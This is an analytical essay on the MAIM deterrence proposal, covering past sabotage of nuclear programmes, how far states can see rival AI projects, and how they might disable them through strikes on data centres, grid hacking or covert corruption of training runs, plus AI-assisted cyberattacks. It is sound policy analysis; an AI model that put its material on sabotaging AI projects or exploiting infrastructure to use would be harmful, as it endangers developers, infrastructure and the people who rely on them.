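Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never formally acknowledged it. Its makers clearly knew the plant in detail. Iran replaced about a thousand centrifuges around that time, and outside estimates of how long the attack delayed its enrichment program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran then enriched more uranium than before. It accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, but in a negotiated agreement that also lifted economic sanctions, so sabotage was at most one of several reasons.

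Of these cases, Stuxnet most resembles the covert sabotage envisaged in MAIM. While it stayed secret, it could delay Iran's nuclear programme but could hardly deter Iran from continuing it.

**Iran, from 2025.** Israel began a bombing campaign in June 2025 that hit nuclear sites and killed nuclear scientists, and American bombers then struck the plants at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attackers knew a great deal about Iran's uranium because international inspectors had been measuring it. The stockpile included more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. Iran's plans for the uranium were less clear, and American intelligence agencies had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

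An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attack had set Iran's nuclear programme back a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its uranium after the attack than before. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, and Iran's retaliation hit data centres in the Gulf.

The 2025 column warned that the first campaign could make an Iranian bomb inevitable, but this was a forecast from the opening days of the war and deserves little weight. The Belfer Center's more careful *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that strikes may halt a programme for a time, but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iran had built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain before the first campaign.

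Iran is also the best evidence that the threat of attack can restrain a programme. For years it enriched uranium to levels with little civilian use but stopped short of making a weapon, perhaps partly for fear of attack. If so, it behaved somewhat as a state would under MAIM, advancing only as far as it thought its enemies would tolerate. It was bombed anyway, which suggests either that the two sides disagreed about where the red line was or that staying behind it offered no protection. Other governments may conclude that it is safer to finish a weapon quickly.

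### Judging MAIM as preemption

Hendrycks and Khoja object to critics who test MAIM against the requirements of nuclear retaliation. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and base their argument on features of AI itself. They also point out that MAD has lasted even though reality has often strained its assumptions, as the Soviet fears of the 1980s confirm. In their view, MAIM has less to do than MAD has had to do, because it would need to hold off destabilizing projects only for some years, until states could move to an arrangement they could verify.

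This reply is reasonable, and it makes the attacks on nuclear programmes the proper comparison. Sabotage looks better by that standard than its critics allow. A delay of a year or two seems small next to the decades of nuclear peace, but it might be very valuable if states used the time to negotiate.

The attacks give less reason for confidence in deterrence. Strategists usually distinguish preemption, striking an enemy who is about to attack, from prevention, striking early because the enemy may become dangerous later. Most of these attacks were preventive, as most sabotage of an AI project would be. In Iraq and Iran, the target responded by working harder, hiding more or both, and the attackers had to consider striking again, which is closer to a sabotage contest than to a deterrence regime.

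The attackers were also much stronger than their targets. Israel and the United States had nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran had none and could not have disabled the attacker's nuclear programme in return. MAIM would have to work between the United States and China, and would require the state that is behind to threaten the one that is ahead. The nuclear record fits what Hendrycks and Khoja call "unstructured preemption" better than the claim that a deterrence regime already exists.

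## Can the powers see enough of each other's AI projects?

Deterring a rival takes more knowledge than bombing its data centre. An attacker needs little more than the address, but a government making a threat has to find out how far the rival's research has got while there is still time to act. The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an intelligence recursion, which is a way of doing research, so a laboratory could begin one without changing its buildings, chips or electricity use.

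### What outsiders can see

The data centres that frontier AI projects need are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they are so large and so hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research institute, look for cooling equipment in satellite images and use its capacity to estimate how much power the chips inside can draw. Building permits and company announcements help them identify the owner and the timetable. In November 2025 Epoch AI opened a public database of large American sites, compiled using these methods. It estimated that the sites held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

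In April 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a broader dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, which they estimate covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15 per cent, but these shares partly reflect how much each country's companies disclose. Governments have better satellites than these researchers and can intercept communications, so the public figures are a minimum for what governments can see.

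American export controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to hide their purchases of advanced chips, which should otherwise be easy to count because very few companies make them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range runs from a number that would barely matter to a national programme to one that could equip one of the world's largest AI sites.

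Anyone can also test the models that companies release. All this gives a fair idea of how much AI a country could build and what it had built some months ago.

### What stays hidden

A satellite image cannot show whether a data centre is training a new system or answering customers' questions, because the same chips do both. Training runs can also be smaller than outsiders assume. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that led the field, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

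An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. The largest AI sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A leading model could therefore be trained in one part of a site while the rest served customers.

Counting chips does not reveal better methods either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of methods and text collections published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. Their experiments were about ten million times smaller than a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the exact factors may not hold at that scale. Chips still matter because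 laboratories need huge amounts of computing for experiments and later stages of training, but two countries with equal numbers of chips could have very different AI capabilities.

Companies also delay releasing their best models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed data on three Anthropic models that the company had not released. According to 机器之心, the latest, from November 2026, scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on public sale, scored 179.4. That gap is wider than the one between two earlier public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so anyone judging Anthropic's capabilities by its products would have underestimated them.

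A threat tied to recursion would depend on knowing how far AI has taken over the research itself, which is the hardest thing to see. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access to Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

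Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together. A spy who stole every document METR saw would have had the same difficulty interpreting them.

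Anthropic had also set an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If people with access to the company's private data can still be unsure months later whether its models crossed its own threshold, a foreign government has little chance of being sure at the time.

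Nuclear programmes are easier to watch than AI projects because they need distinctive facilities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets, which few governments would allow.

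### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made the fullest case that MAIM fails on this point. He accepts that states have good reason to watch one another's AI projects, but gives four reasons to doubt that they can do it well enough.

First, the powers may watch the wrong things. The original MAIM proposal emphasises computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold adds algorithms, model designs, more efficient use of data, talent and energy. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025 because it performed well for much less money than American companies were spending. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence had given little warning, though agencies may have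 known things that the officials never read.

A laboratory could also make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before anyone abroad clearly understood it. The work is also spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs less concentrated computing, but Arnold replies that these tools might arrive after the critical point has passed.

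His last reason is that watching rivals can itself cause trouble. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to get there. A state that fears sabotage therefore has reason to hide its work, and perhaps to spread false information that makes it look further behind.

These problems could cause two kinds of mistake. American agencies might overlook a new model design in China and act too late. Or they might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack a harmless project. Arnold thinks the fear of acting too late could make false alarms more dangerous. Each government would know that the other might strike on weak evidence, which would give it a reason to strike first.

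False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of the projects an intelligence agency assesses is a real bid for superintelligence. The agency recognises nine in ten real bids and wrongly flags one in twenty harmless projects. In a thousand assessments, it would raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in six would be correct. A second, independent check of the flagged projects, with the same error rates, would raise the proportion to about three in four. But a government that fears a sudden breakthrough may not think it has time for a second check.

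Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely. They reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and transparency would reduce them. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM makes the world more dangerous, but it does little to show that MAIM exists. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing cannot reliably punish a dangerous project or spare a safe one, so the rival gains little by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect poor visibility to push states towards early or mistaken escalation, which is how a sabotage contest would begin.

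### Spies and laboratory security

Espionage could reveal some of what the powers cannot otherwise see. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files on the chips and software behind Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The copying began in May 2022, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024.

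An intruder also got into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI in early 2023 and read employees' conversations about the company's technology. The breach became public more than a year later, when the *New York Times* reported it. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, but a state could presumably have done the same.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. This sort of copying can help a company catch up, but it reveals little about models that Anthropic has not released.

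These cases are better evidence of theft than of monitoring. Ding's files would have helped someone build a supercomputer, but they would not have shown over time how close Google was to automating its research. Successful long-term spying would be much less likely to end up in court, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

Public official assessments are also too general to answer the question. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That describes an ambition, but a government planning sabotage would need to know about particular projects, and any assessments of those are presumably secret.

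Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", and Arnold agrees that even the biggest American ones guard their secrets poorly. RAND concluded in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* that protecting models from the most capable states would take significantly more investment over several years. Companies may now be starting to make that investment. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed training of the company's next frontier model by at least six weeks to put more effort into alignment research and protecting its models from theft.

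Better protection creates a problem for MAIM, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a standoff based on sabotage needs laboratories secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to look inside and interfere. In May 2025, it judged that visibility was probably high, because training took many thousands of advanced chips, but might not stay high. Laboratories are unlikely to choose this middle level of security to reassure a rival, but they might end up there because better protection costs too much.

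The two countries also differ in what they can see of each other's projects. American companies publish a great deal about themselves, and the news reaches China quickly. Anthropic published its data on unreleased models on 4 December 2026, and 机器之心 had a detailed account online in Beijing the next morning. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the leading ones have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home.

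But many Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and examine it without asking the developer. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used public weights to separate progress in the first stage of training from later progress. He found that among models that predicted text equally well after the first stage, newer ones were more capable. The scores of these matched models on a general index of ability rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. Outsiders can't make this comparison with Claude or GPT-6, because their weights are secret.

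American analysts can inspect a released Chinese model, but they still have to guess about the one its developer is training now. Chinese analysts learn about some unreleased American models, but only what the companies choose to publish. Companies in both countries share this information voluntarily, and one that feared sabotage or was about to take a decisive lead would have good reason to stop sharing it.

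### The acceleration of 2026

A recent change at OpenAI shows how long an important development can stay out of public view. AI developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses on 22 November 2026. He hoped developers would use the measure to agree on shared safety limits.

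Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

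The public therefore learned of the change about nine months after it began. The full delay was longer, because OpenAI must have done the work before it released the models. Meanwhile, people could see that the models were improving but not that the underlying trend had changed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare transparency from a closed laboratory. Pachocki wrote that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", so he evidently thought competitors had not already worked it out.

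Some outsiders believe they could have. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that a model from around March 2026 brought together two years of research, and many people in the industry knew that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining before that. A good analyst might have drawn the right conclusion in the spring. But gw was explaining a curve that OpenAI had already published, which is much easier than predicting it.

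It is also unclear how much the curve means. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was a measurement artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. METR also found that general ability had not accelerated as much as pretraining had, according to 机器之心.

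Pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4o scored 127. A spy who stole the loss figures in 2024 might have reported that OpenAI was making no progress in the year it introduced reasoning models. In 2026, a spy relying on loss figures might have raised too much alarm.

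Chinese intelligence may have known everything about OpenAI's acceleration before November, but what it knew is not public. Such secret knowledge would help China plan, but it would deter OpenAI or Washington only if they suspected that China was watching and might act on what it saw.

### How much warning is enough?

Breakout time is a term from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Inspectors can estimate it from the size of a country's uranium stockpile and the number and type of its centrifuges. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate it for AI, because nobody knows how much research separates today's systems from superintelligence, or how quickly AI could do that research.

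For a threat of sabotage to work, a rival must be able to notice a breakout, decide what to do and disable the project in less than the breakout time. Estimates of that time differ enormously. MIRI's critique of MAIM warns that a recursion could take days to weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Arnold mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's even faster scenario, a takeoff in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time.

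The evidence from 2026 does not settle this. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That is far from an overnight leap, but people were still directing the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is a guess about when recursion might start, and it gives little indication of how long recursion would take to produce superintelligence.

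Faster research also makes old intelligence less useful. If an agency's picture of a rival is three months out of date and the pace of research has doubled, the agency has missed what would once have been six months of progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even in a month. The agency would then have missed two and a half years' worth of progress in the first case and thirty years' worth in the second.

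Even "months to years" may not be long enough. A government that took nine months to notice a recursion would still have time to respond if the recursion took two years, but not if it took six months. Intelligence agencies should notice sooner than the public, but they would then have to persuade their leaders. Kennedy and Johnson had years of warning about China's bomb, yet their officials were still debating what to do weeks before the test.

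Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion proves too close to superintelligence, states could agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. This would give them more time, but more ordinary research would cross the line, and governments would have to tell harmless projects from dangerous ones at the stage when they look most alike. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspection and verification to help with that, but states have not yet built such a system.

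A slower recursion would still leave some dangers. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period when states are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. In the same volume, Miles Brundage argues that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. If both are right, a breakout slow enough for rivals to detect would also give states longer to misjudge each other.

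## Can states disable a rival's AI project today?

In 2026 Iran disabled several large data centres for months, mainly with cheap drones. A state can therefore disable the buildings that AI runs in, but disabling a frontier AI project is harder because its developer usually has other sites, copies of its models, and staff who know how to start again.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) describes fires at the sites and banking apps failing across the region.

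Early news reports, including Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), counted three data centres as struck. Amazon specified that drones hit the two Emirati sites directly, while a drone exploding nearby damaged the one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centres, so that customers can survive the loss of one. This precaution failed in Bahrain in April, when a second zone went down and took the whole region offline. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the April disruption to further drone strikes and quotes Amazon's admission that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

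On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027 (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the sites as still offline that week. Amazon said in a statement that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

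All of that comes from Amazon, which had no reason to exaggerate its losses. The evidence for the attack of 21 July is weaker. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) notes that Amazon had moved its operations out of the facility since early April. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, treats the July attack as real and cites satellite images of extensive damage, but Amazon declined to comment. It is unclear how much of that damage dates from July, and the claim that the site was destroyed comes from Iran.

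CNN counted at least five attacks on data centres in the Gulf region by early August. One was an American attack on an Iranian data centre, so both Iran and the United States were treating data centres as military targets.

### What the attacks were for

Iran's stated reasons for the attacks were unrelated to superintelligence. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and Amazon does hold part of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. They also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Iranian state media said the July attack was also retaliation for alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction.

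Responsible Statecraft cites reports that the American military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war. Amazon's cloud has sites around the world, so this work may not have run at the Gulf sites at all. Even if it did, Iran would have been attacking AI already in use against it, which is a more ordinary wartime aim than stopping a rival from building something in the future.

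Iran struck regional cloud centres in neighbouring countries that had no nuclear weapons, during a war that had already begun. The centres served banks, businesses and governments, and there is no public sign that anyone was training a frontier model in them. Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, attacked the other's territory.

The strikes are still evidence that data centres in general, whether in Bahrain, Virginia or Inner Mongolia, are hard to protect from air attack. According to an analysis by AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states, Amazon designs its physical security mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. An insurance executive told CNN that data centres are giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment, and that little can be done to protect them from bombs.

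Repairs were also slow, even though Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other capital investment in 2026. But six months is a poor measure of how long such repairs would take in peacetime, because Amazon had good reason not to install new equipment within range of another attack.

### Losing a site and losing a project

The data that Amazon could not recover had existed in only one place. A frontier developer can easily avoid this by keeping copies of its models and code elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. If the developer has such copies, it will still have its models and code after a missile destroys one data centre, though it will lose the machines there.

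The machines matter too, because training and experiments need enormous numbers of them. A developer that loses a hundred thousand advanced chips may find nobody with that many to spare, whereas a bank can move its website to another region in a few days. An executive at one of Amazon's partner companies told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. An attack on a developer's largest site could therefore slow its research considerably, especially if the attacker also hit the sites it would move the work to.

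Bombing an AI project in the United States or China would also require greater range than Iran needed to reach Bahrain, a few hundred kilometres away. A missile from China to Texas would have to cross the Pacific. The Pentagon's annual reports on China's military have said that Beijing may be exploring intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, and that such weapons would let it threaten the continental United States. The American military already has stealth bombers and long-range cruise missiles, but it would face much stronger air defences over China than it faced over Iran.

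Distance does not reliably protect a data centre. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than a hundred small drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from the front, and the attack damaged or destroyed a number of strategic bombers. A state able to run a similar operation abroad could presumably reach a data centre, which is usually easier to approach than a bomber base.

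### Burying, defending and dispersing data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The obvious response is to build underground, but they estimate that this takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could raise the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. If a large site takes two years to build above ground, it would take six to ten years underground.

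They list other drawbacks of building underground. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer is much harder underground than cooling a small installation. A developer that later needed ten times as many chips could hardly enlarge a cavern to fit them. Rivals could sabotage the site during the years of construction, and hackers and disloyal employees could still reach it once it opened.

The Gulf strikes suggest that an attacker can reach data centres without hypersonic missiles. Iran used slower weapons that air defences can shoot down, and its drones still got through to two data centres in the Emirates, which already had advanced American interceptors. The strikes do not test the claim about hypersonic missiles itself, because Iran did not use any.

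The best test of this argument so far is the Emirates' plan for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus was to draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce, on a single site of 26 square kilometres. In September 2026 six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising the plan because of the war. The campus will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials were considering putting some of the centres underground. The redesign also includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

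The sources were anonymous, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or timetables, so the plan can't be used to confirm the figure of three to five times as long. The plan is consistent with the broader argument that burial is unattractive, since officials were considering mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military files, while the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is to continue with some added protection from air attack. Data centres already operate in old mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe, but putting a gigawatt of AI chips underground is a different task.

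The paper concentrates on buried data centres, but dispersed ones are a more serious problem for its argument. Once a developer has spread its computing over many sites, no single strike will stop it. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models, released in 2023, across several data centres, so a training run does not have to stay in one place. Dispersal has drawbacks, since the sites need fast connections and each one is still easy to damage. But the attacker would have to strike many places at about the same time, and could not present that as an isolated warning.

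Protection will also cost money, wherever the sites are. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects future data centres in the Gulf to be more expensive and slower to build. The Next Web attributes this to stronger buildings, anti-drone equipment, insurance and disrupted supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome some of this expense, because it slows research.

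### The Abu Dhabi lease

OpenAI expected to take 1 gigawatt, or 20 per cent, of the Abu Dhabi campus's capacity, but it had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

Iran's threat to attack the site is one possible explanation for the delay. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the site, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, a location that had not been public. The video thus showed that Iran knew the location of the AI project it was threatening.

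The timing weakens the case for Iran's influence. OpenAI and the Emirates announced their plans in May 2025, and OpenAI had already gone nine months without signing a lease when the war began. The company is also still pursuing business in the country. It told Reuters that it was making good progress there, and on 2 November Sam Altman signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, government and investment. The main one, reported in Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026), was a partnership to use AI throughout the state oil company.

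In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argued in May that Iran had wanted to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans and had failed. The later reports support only part of this. Iran seems to have made the Emirates reconsider where and how to build, but they are still building, as states do in a sabotage contest.

### Chinese access to American infrastructure

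A cyberattack would let a state damage a project without drones or missiles, and it would be easier to deny. The most important public evidence concerns a Chinese hacking group that Western companies and governments call Volt Typhoon.

In February 2024 the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies warned publicly that the group had entered the networks of American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group's targets and behaviour did not look like ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war.

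One known victim of the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which supplies electricity and water to a few towns. The security company Dragos found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days. China denies responsibility for the campaign, but in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had nearly admitted it at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

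American intelligence agencies also connect this access with a war. They wrote in their 2025 threat assessment that China could consider attacking critical infrastructure if it believed a major conflict with the United States was imminent, to cause panic and slow the movement of American forces. No public findings link the access to AI. China could use it against a data centre, but doing so might reveal the access and deprive China of an option it was saving for a conflict over Taiwan.

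### American offensive capacity

The United States publishes far more about foreign intrusions than about its own. A 2012 presidential directive, which Edward Snowden leaked the next year, told officials to identify foreign targets where cyberattacks could serve American interests. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed potentially disruptive software in Russia's power grid. President Trump called the report untrue.

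In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Trump said afterwards that American expertise had turned off most of the city's lights, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff named Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, among the units involved. Neither man explained what had caused the blackout, and American aircraft were bombing targets around the city at the time.

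There is even less evidence about American access to Chinese networks. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's official time, which its power, finance and communications networks rely on. Washington did not confirm this. The United States is widely believed to have helped make Stuxnet, so it probably has access to some important Chinese networks, but the extent of that access, and whether it includes any AI developer, is secret.

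### From a power grid to an AI project

An attacker with access to a power grid would still need several things to go right to stop an AI project, although such access is sometimes treated as sufficient.

To black out a data centre by hacking the grid, a state needs access to the company that supplies its power, and must keep that access until the day it is needed. The blackout also has to last. When Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian electricity customers in December 2015, engineers restored the supply within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand. Data centres have backup power for short failures. Some AI developers are also building their own power stations, mostly because the grid cannot supply them quickly enough. The Next Web reports that Elon Musk's company xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines. These can also be attacked, but hacking the regional grid does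 not automatically give an attacker control of them.

A sudden stop does not have to ruin a training run, because equipment often fails and developers regularly save their progress. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day, but it still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. A power cut would be worse than most of these interruptions, but the company would restart from its last saved copy.

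To do more lasting harm, an attacker would have to damage equipment that is slow to replace or get inside the developer's systems. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize the second approach, suggesting that hackers or insiders could quietly make a training run produce a disappointing model. Training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so the developer might never suspect an attack. They recommend that states prepare more such methods so they don't have to rely on missiles.

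Meta's figures give this idea some support, since a team that deals with eight faults a day may not check each one for sabotage. But secret sabotage requires much more knowledge than spying does. The attacker has to understand a system that the developer keeps changing, do enough damage to matter, and escape detection by the tests that engineers run when a model performs worse than expected. Outsiders have broken into AI companies and read confidential material, as in the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's discussion forum, but nobody has publicly shown that a state can alter a frontier model in training without the developer noticing.

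### What AI does for attackers and defenders

AI has reduced the human labour that hacking requires. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. The attackers succeeded in a few cases. Claude's output sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check it.

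A larger change came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic at first withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

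The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders and trying to throw them out, so the result is better evidence about weakly protected networks than about a well-guarded laboratory.

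In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could no longer rule out that its AI had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its classification of dangerous abilities. OpenAI reserves this level for a model that could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI did not say that it had confirmed such an ability.

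If AI can do most of the work of a long and complicated intrusion, a state could search for ways into many more companies at once, including the smaller suppliers that AI projects depend on. It could also replace lost access more quickly, which would make hacking a more dependable way to threaten a rival. The people who can manage such intrusions have been scarce, and their skills would matter less.

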